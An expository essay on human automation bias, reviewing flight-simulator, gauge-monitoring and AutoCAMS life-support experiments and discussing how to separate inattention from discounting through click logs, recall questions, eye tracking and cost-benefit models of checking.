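# How the availability, salience and cost of contradictory information affect automation bias, and how to test it

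## Automation bias and the three variables

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing other information. An aid is any automated system that warns, diagnoses or recommends while a person makes the decision, such as a cockpit alert, a fault diagnosis in a control room, or a program that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. Relying on an aid is usually sensible, because most aids are right most of the time. It leads to errors when the person follows the aid even though other information, often on the same panel, shows that it is wrong.

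The standard example is a simulated engine fire. An electronic checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although they could read cockpit indicators that contradicted it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) retells the experiment and reports that 75% of the pilots followed the electronic checklist, while 25% made the same error with a traditional one. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), who ran the experiment, concluded in *Electronic Checklists* that a checklist discourages crews from gathering information if it encourages them to read the state of the system from the checklist rather than from the system itself.

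Those two percentages probably rest on very few crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes what looks like the same simulation, with twelve crews from one airline spread across two electronic checklists and a paper one. An even split would put four crews on each, so 75% would be three crews and 25% would be one. If four of eight crews err and chance alone decides which checklist each crew had, a gap at least that large in that direction occurs in 17 of 70 possible arrangements, or about 24%. The engine fire results show that trained pilots can make this error, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

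A commission error is following an aid's wrong advice, and an omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it. Attributing either error to automation bias requires identifying contradictory information, which is evidence independent of the aid that shows it gave wrong advice or missed a problem. Verification means checking the aid's advice against other information before acting on it. Complacency, a term from research on people who monitor automated systems, means checking a system less than a stated standard requires. An operator can be complacent for weeks without making an error, as long as the system works.

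Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if the contradictory information was within the person's reach. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows automation bias if the instruments visibly disagree with it, but has only been misinformed if nothing contradicts it. They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. In the 2003 Iraq War, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system followed its automated classification and shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Jovchevski and colleagues count this as automation bias because the operators had seen that some of the displays were incorrect. But knowing that a system is unreliable is weaker than having evidence that a particular aircraft is friendly, and only such evidence is contradictory information in the strict sense.

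In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a laboratory experiment with 80 students, divided into one group with an automated aid and one without. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that both groups were told the ordinary instruments were 100% reliable. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail. Each student flew eight simulated trials of a little over eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressing a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and watching four gauges for needles that entered a red zone. The aid announced these events and indicated which button to press. The experimenters warned the aided students that it might miss events or give faulty directions, so the students had good reason to believe the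 instruments when the two disagreed. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that called for a response, and on another six it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted.

The aided students made an average of 3.92 commission errors out of six opportunities, or about 65%. Only one student made none, and 23% made all six. On the six events where the aid was silent, aided students missed an average of 2.44 and unaided students 0.18. The report's discussion also gives 65% as the aided students' accuracy on these silent events, which is inconsistent with 2.44 misses out of six. The aid still did more good than harm, since the aided group responded correctly to 88.67 events out of 100 and the unaided group to 83.68.

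The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when its directives were right 94% of the time, so their errors didn't simply come from overrating it. In the questionnaire, commission errors correlated most strongly (.66) with the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints. The students filled in the questionnaire after the session, so this feeling may be an excuse as much as a cause, but it at least suggests that some of them had stopped watching.

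### Three routes to a commission error

When a student presses the button for a gauge that is not in the red, an observer cannot tell why from the button press alone. The student may never have looked at the gauge, may have looked but failed to register where the needle was, or may have registered it and trusted the aid more.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, separated these routes. Incomplete checking means acting before consulting all the information needed to test the advice. Looking without seeing means consulting the contradictory information without taking it in. Discounting means taking it in but following the aid anyway. The first two are failures of attention, because the person decides without registering the contradiction. Discounting is a judgement about which source to believe. It was a bad judgement in Skitka's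 task, where the students knew that the gauges were always right, but it would be a good one wherever the aid is more accurate than the instruments.

In 1999, Skitka and her co-authors distinguished between not seeking information and discounting it. Manzey and colleagues added a third possibility, looking without seeing, based on an experiment with a simulated life-support system. Fifty-six engineering students supervised the system and repaired its faults, 42 of them with an aid that diagnosed each fault. The readings needed to test a diagnosis stayed hidden until the operator clicked on them, and then remained visible for ten seconds, so the computer's log recorded which readings each operator had opened. After three blocks of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. The fault was not especially hard, since 13 of the 14 students who worked without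 an aid diagnosed it correctly.

Of the 18, seven had not opened all the necessary readings, while the other eleven had. This was surprising because earlier experiments with essentially the same task had suggested that most commission errors came from incomplete checking. The eleven had the contradiction on their screens and either did not take it in or overrode it. People who followed the wrong diagnosis also spent less time on each reading than people who caught it, which suggests that they looked at the readings without taking them in. They may instead have discounted what they read, since someone who has already decided to trust the aid has little reason to linger over a reading. Distinguishing between these explanations requires measuring what people took in, as well as recording what they opened.

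Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people do not consult accessible evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they follow the aid although they are aware of the evidence. They compare weak bias to negligence and treat strong bias as undue deference to a machine. Someone who opened every reading but failed to notice that one was wrong fits neither description, because that person did check the evidence and did not knowingly defer to the aid.

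### The integrated model

Research on complacency and research on automation bias developed separately, the first focusing on monitoring and the second on decisions. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), proposed one model for both.

The model starts with complacency potential, an operator's tendency to rely on a particular system. This tendency grows with the system's reliability and consistency and varies with the operator's attitudes and experience. At this stage, the operator is disposed to give the system less attention but has not yet done so.

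Whether the disposition affects behaviour depends on the situation, including the operator's workload and state. When it does, the operator shows an attentional bias, checking fewer readings or processing them only superficially, and then loses awareness of what the system is doing. In the life-support task, for example, a student might accept a diagnosis of a blocked valve without independently knowing how much gas is flowing through it.

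An operator's inattention leads to an error only if the aid fails. If the aid is right, the inattentive operator takes the same action as a careful one, probably sooner. A wrong directive, however, leads to a commission error, and a missed event leads to an omission error.

Two feedback loops change the operator's tendency to rely on the aid. The tendency becomes stronger each time the operator relies on the aid and nothing goes wrong, and weaker when the aid fails and the operator finds out. Later evidence suggests that the loops are unequal. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that experiencing the aid's failures had stronger effects than experiencing it working well. They also cite earlier studies in which participants who had never met a failure during training verified less than those who had. In an experiment, the first failure (the first wrong output after a run of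 correct ones) is therefore a different event from every later failure.

Instruction seems to reduce automation bias less than experience does, though the claim in the review's abstract that training or instructions cannot prevent it is too strong. In another experiment in her report, Skitka had 144 students work on the gauge task alone or in pairs. Telling them that they must verify every directive, printing the word "Verify" beside each one, or adding a second crew member did not reliably reduce commission errors. Teaching them about omission and commission errors cut commission errors by about a third, from 3.84 out of six with the usual training to 2.59, which is still well short of prevention.

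The model has two difficulties, the first of which concerns workload. Parasuraman and Manzey tie complacency to situations in which manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention. Yet automation bias also appears when people have only one task, such as reading X-rays for cancer or interpreting electrocardiograms, according to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary of a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera. A radiologist with nothing else to do can still read an image superficially, so attention may still explain the bias, but competition between tasks cannot fully explain it.

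The other difficulty is explaining discounting, in which a person reads the gauge correctly but overrides it. In the model, the tendency leads to error through a loss of attention and awareness, and this person has lost neither. Parasuraman and Manzey leave room for such cases. They concede that researchers had treated automation bias as a kind of decision bias, and claim only that it *also* depends on attentional processes. The model does not specify how much it depends on them, or whether the amount is the same in every situation.

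### The 2010 proposal

In one sentence of their review's conclusion, Parasuraman and Manzey suggest that the role of attention in automation bias may depend on the availability and salience of the contradictory information, and on the cost of obtaining it. They propose this as a topic for research, not as a finding from the experiments they reviewed.

The screen from Skitka's experiment illustrates the three variables. Suppose the aid, in the top left corner, reports that the third gauge has entered the red zone and prompts the operator to press the button for that gauge. But the needle on the third gauge, in the lower left corner, is in its normal range.

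Availability is whether the operator can get contradictory information, and how much of it. An experimenter can remove the information by blanking the on-screen gauge, or add to it with a second, independent sensor for the same quantity. When the gauge is blank, the operator has no way to find out that the aid is wrong, so the operator's errors no longer meet the usual definition of automation bias. The error rate in that condition is a baseline for what people do when they have only the aid to go on.

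Salience is how strongly the contradictory information draws attention once it is displayed. It was low on Skitka's screen for this kind of event, because the contradictory information was a needle that stayed in its normal position, on a gauge that looked like its neighbours. A designer could increase salience without changing what the gauges show by putting a flashing border around any gauge whose reading contradicts the aid's message.

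Access cost is the time, actions, mental effort or money that verification takes, and the other work neglected to do it. For Skitka's students it was a glance away from the tracking task. If they had needed to click on the gauge to reveal it for ten seconds, as in the life-support simulator, the information would have been just as available, but its access cost would have been higher. The variables are easy to confuse in practice. Moving the gauge to a far corner of the screen makes it less noticeable and lengthens the glance, so an effect of the move could be due to either salience or cost.

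The claim that these variables matter could mean that they change how many commission errors people make, or that they change what share of those errors is due to attention rather than discounting. The sentence in the review is about the share, but the most obvious experiment, which varies the display and counts the errors, measures only the number.

A little algebra shows how far apart these can be. Let *a* be the probability that an operator who receives wrong advice consults the contradictory information and takes it in. Let *d* be the probability that an operator who has taken it in follows the aid anyway. Assume, for simplicity, that everyone who has not taken it in follows the aid. Then the rate of commission errors is

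E = (1 − a) + a·d

where the first term is the errors due to attention and the second is the errors due to discounting. Attention's share of the errors is (1 − a)/E. Now suppose that a new display halves the error rate, from 60% to 30%. The numbers below are invented, and all three outcomes fit that result.

| | a | d | Error rate | Attention's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old display | 0.50 | 0.20 | 60% | 83% |
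| New display, outcome 1 | 0.875 | 0.20 | 30% | 42% |
| New display, outcome 2 | 0.75 | 0.067 | 30% | 83% |
| New display, outcome 3 | 0.70 | 0 | 30% | 100% |

In outcome 1, more people take in the contradiction, but those who do are as likely to discount it as before, so discounting now accounts for most of the remaining errors. In outcome 3, everyone who notices the contradiction stops discounting it, and all the remaining errors are failures of attention. An experimenter could not distinguish the two outcomes from error rates alone. The difference matters in practice because a still more noticeable gauge might help in outcome 3 but would do much less in outcome 1, where most of the people who err have already read it.

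Published error rates therefore do not test the proposal by themselves. The 75% from the engine fire and the 65% from the gauge task are totals that do not separate errors by route. The life-support experiment comes closer, since seven of its 18 errors are known to have involved incomplete checking. The other eleven could have been discounting or looking without seeing, so attention could account for anywhere from 39% to 100% of the errors.

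## Finding out why an operator followed wrong advice

Eleven of the 18 commission errors in the life-support experiment remain unexplained, because the operators had opened every reading that contradicted the aid. The simulator, AutoCAMS, records only what people open, so operators in a follow-up experiment were questioned just after they had decided, to find out what they had taken in.

### The AutoCAMS task

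AutoCAMS simulates the life-support system of a remote space capsule. Its five subsystems keep oxygen, cabin pressure (through nitrogen), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within a target range, and they run automatically until something breaks. Nine malfunctions are possible, all in the oxygen or nitrogen subsystem, such as a blocked valve, a leaking valve or a defective sensor. When one occurs, an alarm comes on and a clock starts. The operator has to identify the cause and order the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the affected subsystem by hand. If the operator orders the wrong repair, the alarm stays red, and the operator has to keep the system stable until the right repair is complete.

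The aid displays a diagnosis as soon as the alarm comes on. In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues compared three versions of it. The first gave only the diagnosis, the second added a list of actions to take, and the third also carried out those actions once the operator confirmed them. Six, seven and five people out of 14, respectively, followed the wrong diagnosis, and these differences were not reliable.

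Each fault has its own pattern of symptoms in the tank levels, flow meters and history graphs, so an operator can check a diagnosis independently by clicking to open these readings. If the readings were always visible, the computer's log would not show which ones the operator checked.

Two other tasks also take some of the operator's attention. The operator has to record the carbon dioxide level every 60 seconds and click an icon as fast as possible whenever it appears, which is about twice a minute. Performance on these tasks can show whether the aid has freed some attention. People got better at recording carbon dioxide as soon as they received the most automated aid, and they spent less time verifying than people who received only a diagnosis. We would expect this if they moved attention from checking to the other tasks, but this aid also carries out the repairs, which leaves more time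 for everything else.

The participants knew how to check a diagnosis. Before the first experiment, they trained for four and a half hours and passed a test on identifying and managing the faults. The experimenters told those who would have an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and explicitly warned them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair. Simple ignorance is therefore unlikely to explain the errors.

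### What the log measures

Verification time is the time from the alarm to the first repair order. Although it is easy to record, it is hard to interpret, because a practised operator who goes straight to the right readings can be faster than a careless one who opens the wrong ones. It can also fail to reflect real differences in how people check the aid's advice. In the second experiment, people who had already met a failure of the aid opened more of the readings they needed than people who had not, but the two groups did not differ significantly in verification time.

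A better measure compares the log with a list of the readings the operator should have opened. Manzey and colleagues drew up such a list by analysing the task. Relevant readings are all those that help to test a given diagnosis, and necessary readings are the subset an operator needs to test it unambiguously. The simplest faults require two readings and harder ones three or four. The hardest require two readings and two control actions, because the operator has to intervene and watch how the system responds.

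The conclusion depends on whether checking is scored against the list of relevant readings or the list of necessary ones. Over the three blocks with the aid, the share of relevant readings that people opened fell, while the share of necessary readings they opened stayed at about 93.5%. The first figure alone would have looked like growing complacency. The second suggests that people were mostly learning which readings they could safely skip. Checking should therefore count as incomplete only when people leave necessary readings unopened.

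Neither share measures how carefully an operator looked at a reading. We can try to measure this from the same log using time per reading, the average time an operator spends on each reading they open.

### Errors after a complete check

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey introduced the comparison with a list of necessary readings in a 2008 experiment with 24 participants. According to Manzey and colleagues, 21% of them followed a wrong diagnosis, which would be five people. In the same year, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested another 24 people on a similar simulation in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, and 75% of them, or 18 people, followed a wrong diagnosis. In both experiments, those who followed the wrong diagnosis had generally not verified it properly, and only a minority of those who had checked everything followed it.

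The rate ranged from 21% to 75% in one laboratory, so it depends heavily on details of the procedure. The second of these experiments also gives a reason to measure checking separately for each of an aid's functions, since a single complacency score would have obscured a difference between them. During training, some participants experienced faults that the aid failed to report, while others only heard that it might fail. Experiencing the missed faults made people less complacent about the alarm and reduced their omission errors, but it had no effect on how they checked diagnoses or on their commission errors. They had apparently learned that the alarm could miss a fault, but not that a diagnosis could be wrong.

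The experiment with the 18 errors did not fit this pattern. The people who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened about the same share of the necessary readings as the people who caught it.

The two groups spent the same time on each reading while the diagnoses were correct. When the wrong diagnosis appeared, the people who caught it slowed down sharply, while those who missed it kept their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues infer that the second group did not notice the contradiction, since noticing it would have made them stop to think. They compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to see something they are looking at.

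The inference is weaker than it looks, partly because the comparison covers all 18 people who erred, including the seven who had skipped necessary readings. The pace of the eleven who had opened everything is not reported separately.

Some of the slowdown may also result from catching the error, because an operator who rejects the aid's diagnosis has to find the correct one before ordering a repair. The timing data count against slow discounting, in which an operator deliberates at length over the conflict and eventually sides with the aid. But they do not rule out quick discounting, in which the operator trusts the aid too much to spend time on the conflict.

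### Asking people what they saw

The second experiment was designed to settle this. Eighty-eight engineering students used the most automated version of the aid, which gave them a wrong diagnosis after either five or twenty correct ones. Half had already seen one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The experimenters told everyone to expect five 30-minute blocks, but the session lasted either one block or four, so that nobody could predict when it would end.

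The simulation stopped as soon as an operator accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. The operator then completed a questionnaire on what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had opened to check it, and how the critical readings related to one another. The last question was included because similar faults can often be told apart only by comparing two readings.

Eleven of the 88 followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what the readings had shown. Three of the four said that nitrogen had been flowing at its standard rate, when the flow had actually been much lower. The fourth could not recall a critical relation between two readings. Only the fifth reported all the contradictory information correctly, and he could not give a clear reason for following the aid anyway.

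Manzey and colleagues classify six of the eleven errors as incomplete checking, four as looking without seeing and one as discounting. On their account, failures of attention caused ten of the errors.

General forgetfulness does not explain why four of the five people who followed the wrong diagnosis could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked. Of the 77 people who caught the error, only four failed to do so. If recall were unrelated to following the aid, at least four of the eight failures would fall among those five people only about once in 5,000 times. Failing to recall and following the aid are therefore related, but either could have led to the other.

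### Classifying one operator

This invented case shows how the classification works. A blocked nitrogen valve reduces the flow to well below its standard rate, but the aid diagnoses a different fault that would leave the flow unchanged. The two necessary readings are the nitrogen flow and the nitrogen tank level. The cabin pressure graph and the oxygen flow are relevant but not necessary. The log is below.

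| Seconds after the alarm | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The aid displays the wrong diagnosis |
| 5 | The operator opens the cabin pressure graph |
| 9 | The operator opens the nitrogen tank level |
| 13 | The operator opens the nitrogen flow |
| 18 | The operator confirms the aid's repair |

The verification time was 18 seconds. The operator opened three of the four relevant readings (75%), including both necessary ones (100%). The operator spent 13 seconds on the three readings, from the first click to the repair order, or about 4.3 seconds each. If the same operator averaged 4.4 seconds per reading when the aid was right, they did not slow down when it was wrong.

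Researchers can use the log to rule out incomplete checking, and the questionnaire to decide between the other two explanations. An operator who remembers the flow as standard counts as having looked without seeing. If the operator correctly remembers that the flow was far too low, they discounted it.

Suppose the operator had opened the nitrogen flow but not the tank level. The rules would class this as incomplete checking, whatever the operator remembered. But the flow alone was enough to refute the diagnosis, so skipping the tank level did not cause the error. The operator had the contradiction on the screen and either failed to take it in or overrode it. Some of the six people whom Manzey and colleagues classed as incomplete checkers may have been in this position. Everyone answered the questionnaire, but the paper does not report what these six remembered.

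An experimenter can avoid this problem by using a fault for which one known reading refutes the aid's diagnosis on its own. The experimenter can then check the log to see whether the operator opened that reading, which is more useful to know. If the contradiction lies in the relation between two readings, as it sometimes does in AutoCAMS, an operator who has opened only one of them has not yet had access to the contradiction, and the original rule is correct.

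### Inattention or rebuilt memory

The questionnaire came after the decision, and people's memories of the evidence for a decision depend partly on what they decided. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports a flight simulator experiment in which an automated message falsely warned pilots of an engine fire. None of the other signs of fire was present, but the pilots shut the engine down. When they later described their decisions, 67% of them remembered at least one supporting sign that had not been there, which the researchers called phantom memory.

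Aviation Today adds two details about what is apparently the same experiment. Before the flights, the researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots who had shut down the engine answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. So they had broken a rule they knew. A pilot who believes he would never shut down an engine because of one message, but remembers shutting one down, may well conclude that there must have been other signs of fire.

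The three students who remembered a standard nitrogen flow made the same kind of mistake. A standard flow was a symptom of the fault that the aid had wrongly diagnosed, so they remembered what they would have seen if the aid had been right. This could have happened in at least three ways. They may never have registered the flow and filled in a value when asked. They may have misread it because they expected it to be standard. Or they may have read it correctly, followed the aid anyway, and later misremembered it to fit their decision. The first two are cases of looking without seeing, and the third is a case of discounting.

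The comparison with the 77 people who caught the error is of limited use because people can infer the reading from the repair they ordered, even without remembering it. Someone who has just ordered the repair for a blocked valve can work out that the flow must have been low. People who rejected the aid would therefore infer the right reading and people who followed it would infer the wrong one, so the groups would differ greatly in recall even if both had paid the same attention to the reading.

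Phantom memory doesn't prove that the students had seen the low flow. The experiment shows that people add evidence they expected to find, which they could do without ever having looked for it, and nobody knows which indicators the pilots looked at. The pilots' reports don't establish that people also forget contradictions they have noticed. In AutoCAMS, the students would have had to forget quickly, because the questions came immediately after the decision. Inattention therefore seems the likelier explanation for most of the four, but the recall data alone cannot establish it.

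In the table, as in the earlier algebra, *a* is the probability of taking in the contradiction, and *d* is the probability of following the aid after taking it in. The table assumes that everyone who caught the wrong diagnosis had taken in the contradiction, and that the six incomplete checkers had not.

| | The four never took it in | The four took it in and misremembered |
|---|---|---|
| Errors due to attention | 10 of 11 (91%) | 6 of 11 (55%) |
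| Errors due to discounting | 1 of 11 (9%) | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| *a* | 78/88 = 0.89 | 82/88 = 0.93 |
| *d* | 1/78 = 0.013 | 5/82 = 0.061 |

The error rate is 12.5% in both columns. Discounting is either rare or accounts for nearly half of the errors, depending on how one interprets four people's answers. Even if the first column is right, eleven errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the share of errors attributed to attention runs from about 59% to nearly 100%.

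The most useful change to the questions would be to ask about something that neither diagnosis implies, such as an arbitrary serial number or coloured label that is added to the flow display and changes from fault to fault. Operators can't work out the label's colour from the repair they ordered, so those who remember it but report a standard flow must have paid some attention to the display. That makes misreading or rebuilt memory more likely. Operators who remember neither the colour nor the flow probably took in very little. Even a careful operator may not notice such a trivial label, however, so the experimenter would need to find out how often people who catch the error remember the label.

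The order of the questions may matter too. If people are first asked what the aid diagnosed, they could use the diagnosis to reconstruct the readings instead of remembering them. Asking about the readings first would be safer. People should also be able to answer that they don't know, and to say how confident they are, because a guess and a vivid false memory look identical on a form where an answer is required.

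The most direct test is to stop some operators just after they have opened the contradictory reading, before they make a decision that could change their memory of it. If these operators report the low flow no better than operators who have already followed the aid, the fault lies in attention. If they report it much better, memory changes after the decision, and the usual questionnaire overstates how often operators look without seeing. A fair comparison must include everyone in both the early and late groups, because the experimenter cannot know which operators in the early group would have erred. The interruption also puts operators on their guard, so their later decisions should not count towards the error rate.

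### Eye tracking

An eye tracker records many times a second where a person is looking. Experimenters usually divide the screen into areas and count fixations, the short pauses when the eyes rest on one spot. Fixations can show whether an operator looked at a reading, while a log of clicks shows only that the operator opened it. In AutoCAMS a reading stays open for ten seconds after the click, whether the operator studies it, glances at it or looks at the carbon dioxide display instead. An operator who clicked on the nitrogen flow but never looked at it would still count as a complete checker in the log.

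Eye tracking also leaves the display unchanged. Hiding readings behind clicks raises their access cost, one of the three variables under study. It may also make them more noticeable, since a reading that appears in response to one's own click is hard to overlook. An experimenter would need eye tracking to find out which gauges people had checked on a screen like the one in Skitka's gauge experiment, where the needles were always visible.

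The sequence of fixations can also provide evidence from before the decision that memory cannot later alter. If an operator looks at the nitrogen flow, returns to the aid's message, looks at the flow again and then confirms the repair, the operator probably noticed the conflict. If the operator later said the flow was standard, that would suggest a reconstructed memory. A single brief fixation is much less informative, because the operator could have quickly discounted the reading or looked at it without taking it in.

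Operators can look at a reading without taking it in. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2007 simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, which combined eye tracking with records of what pilots did. Some pilots looked at their flight management system's mode indicator and still made errors that suggested they did not know the mode. An experimenter who treated fixations as proof of awareness would have concluded that these pilots discounted the indicator, when they had probably not registered it.

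Longer looking is better evidence of attention, but it has the same weakness as time per reading. Manzey and colleagues also cite Schriver and colleagues, who found in 2008 that experts paid more attention to the relevant cues when a failure was present, and that more attention went with more accurate decisions.<br>

 Noticing a problem is itself a reason to keep looking, so the extra attention may follow from the detection as well as cause it.

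People can also take in information without looking directly at it. A flashing border at the edge of the screen can alert an operator whose eyes are on the tracking task, even though the eye tracker would record no fixation on the gauge. This matters most in experiments on salience, where a more noticeable display might reduce the number of fixations on the contradictory reading while increasing the number of people who know what it shows. An experimenter who counted only fixations would conclude that the display had made people less aware of the reading, when recall questions would show the opposite.

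## How much checking is reasonable, and how much to expect

A click log or an eye tracker shows how much an operator checked, but a researcher needs a separate standard to judge whether that was enough. The standard can't be whether the operator caught the fault, because a careful operator can still miss one. For example, an operator who checks a gauge every 30 seconds is being careful if the gauge normally drifts over several minutes, but will miss a fault that appears and disappears between two checks.

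Much of the earlier research on complacency had inferred it from missed failures. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that someone with several things to watch should seldom look at one that hardly ever goes wrong, and will therefore miss some of its rare failures. To show complacency, a researcher has to compare the operator's checking with the best available strategy. Moray, who developed the argument in *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour* (2003), describes an operator as complacent if they check less than that strategy requires, sceptical if they check more, and "eutactic" if they get it about right. *Complacency*, a critique of the word by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, also quotes Moray and Inagaki's complaint that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for a missed signal.

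People miss a lot even without automation. In *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018), 86 students watched six dials on a screen and had to press the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a line. They responded within half a second of about 48% of the crossings in their first video and 51% in their seventh. The task was hard, with roughly one crossing every second, and half a second is a strict limit. But complacency about automation can't explain the misses, because the students had no automation to rely on.

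### The sampling theorem as a standard

Moray and Inagaki looked for a standard in the sampling theorem, a result from communication engineering. A pointer's bandwidth, *W*, is the highest frequency in its movement, in cycles per second (Hz). At least 2*W* regular samples per second are enough to reconstruct the whole movement. If a pointer never swings back and forth faster than once every ten seconds, an ideal observer has to check it at least once every five seconds.

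John Senders tested people against the theorem in 1964. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key at each crossing, while a film camera between the dials recorded their eyes. The dials had bandwidths of 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 Hz. As Eisma and colleagues report, the number of looks per second at a dial was close to

looks per second = 0.05 + 2.44*W*

which is slightly more than the theorem requires. The students had apparently learned how fast each dial moved and shared out their looks accordingly.

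Senders got a different result with six dials, in experiments reported in his thesis almost 20 years after the 1964 study. (Parasuraman and Manzey's review describes the 1964 study itself as using up to six gauges.) Five high-school students again looked more often at faster dials, but the fitted line was much flatter, at 0.18 + 0.61*W*. They looked at the slowest dial about 0.20 times a second, when 0.06 would have been enough, and at the fastest about 0.47 times a second, when the theorem requires 0.96. The bandwidths add up to 1.2 Hz in both set-ups, so an ideal observer would need a total of 2.4 looks per second in each. The fitted lines imply totals of about 3.1 with four dials and 1.8 with six.

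It's hard to say whether the students with six dials looked often enough. If an observer can also read a pointer's speed at each look, the theorem requires only *W* looks per second, and 0.47 looks per second is almost exactly right for the fastest dial. The required rate therefore changes by a factor of two depending on what we assume people can see in a glance.

A more basic problem is that neither the theorem nor Senders's study accounts for the other gauges going unwatched while an operator looks at one. The theorem also ignores importance, so under it a cabin temperature gauge needs as many looks as an engine temperature gauge that moves at the same speed. And it gives the rate needed to reconstruct everything a pointer does, although an operator usually needs to know only whether the pointer has left its normal range. People seem to take advantage of this. Eisma and colleagues found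 that students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the line as when it was 45 degrees away, which no fixed schedule would produce.

Jaime Carbonell proposed a model that does account for the downside of looking at an instrument, which is that it delays looks at the others. The risk on each neglected instrument is the probability that its pointer has crossed its limit multiplied by the harm from missing it, and this risk grows with the time since the last look. The best strategy is always to look at the instrument with the highest risk. The same reasoning gives a simple rule for checking an aid.

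### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that the aid's advice is wrong, *q* the chance that a check reveals the error if there is one, *L* the loss from following wrong advice, and *C* the cost of the check. An operator who does not check loses *pL* on average. An operator who checks pays *C* and still loses *L* whenever the advice is wrong and the check fails to reveal it, for a total of *C* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. Checking is the better choice when that total is smaller than *pL*, which simplifies to

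*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

Suppose the aid is wrong 5% of the time, a check reveals 90% of its errors, and following wrong advice loses 100 points. A check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.9 × 100 = 4.5 points, so the operator should check if checking costs 2 points but not if it costs 8. The table shows what happens over 100 pieces of advice, five of them wrong.

| Cost of a check | Chance that it reveals an error | Worth of a check | Points lost by always checking | Points lost by never checking |
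|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 250 | 500 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 850 | 500 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 500 | 500 |

In the second row, the best strategy is to follow all five pieces of wrong advice. An experimenter who looked only at the wrong advice would record a commission error rate of 100% and might conclude that the operator was badly complacent, even though more checking would have lost points.

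The third row describes an inattentive operator, whose checks reveal only 40% of errors. Each check is worth 2 points and costs 2 points, so the operator does equally well without checking. A person who knows that they are too tired or too busy to take in a reading has a good reason not to open it. Inattention can therefore lead to incomplete checking even in someone who weighs costs correctly.

A quick look can also be a sensible choice. If a careful check deducts 3 points and reveals 90% of errors, its average net gain is 1.5 points. If a glance deducts 1 point and reveals 40%, its average net gain is 1 point. The careful check is slightly better, but if its deduction rises to 4 points, the glance is better. Some looking without seeing may therefore result from a reasonable habit of glancing.

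The rule assumes that an operator who discovers an error acts on the discovery, and that checking never does harm. But people sometimes misread an instrument and reject correct advice. If that happened on 2% of checks of correct advice, and each mistake also lost 100 points, the value of a check would fall by 0.95 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.9 points, from 4.5 to 2.6.

Operators also rarely know *p*, so they have to estimate it from experience, and a long run of correct advice is evidence that the aid is reliable. Someone who starts with no idea how reliable the aid is can use a standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* pieces of advice, *k* of them wrong, the estimated chance that the next is wrong is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five correct diagnoses the estimate is 14%, and a check in our example is worth about 12.9 points. After 20 it is 4.5%, and a check is worth about 4.1 points.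 If a check costs 8 points, a rational operator would check after five correct diagnoses but not after 20.

The estimate jumps from 4.5% to 8.7% if the twenty-first diagnosis is wrong, but falls only to 4.3% if it is correct. A single failure should therefore change an operator's behaviour far more than a single success, which is the pattern Manzey and colleagues found. Ordinary learning would lead operators to check less over a run of correct advice and sharply more after the first failure, so neither change is evidence of a bias by itself.

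The way a model assigns costs to attention can change how much checking counts as reasonable. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, assigned costs to the ways people divided their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In their model the best strategy doesn't depend on the automation's reliability, whereas in the rule above reliability determines *p* and so the whole benefit of a check. When they applied the model to published data, the monitoring of people with constantly reliable automation had a higher cost than other people's, but it grew more efficient with time. Bagheri and Jamieson treat this improvement as evidence against complacency. It is evidence against the explanation that people become steadily more careless, but people can improve and still fall well short of the best strategy.

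### Do the AutoCAMS results rule out a rational strategy?

Parasuraman and Manzey claim that the studies do show complacency, because the researchers scored checking against a list of required readings instead of inferring complacency from errors. On this view, people who opened fewer readings than the list required had checked too little.

The list answers only part of Moray's objection. It requires people to open all the necessary readings every time, regardless of how much effort that takes or how likely the diagnosis is to be right. An operator who skips one reading therefore counts as complacent whether the aid fails once in six diagnoses or once in 6,000.

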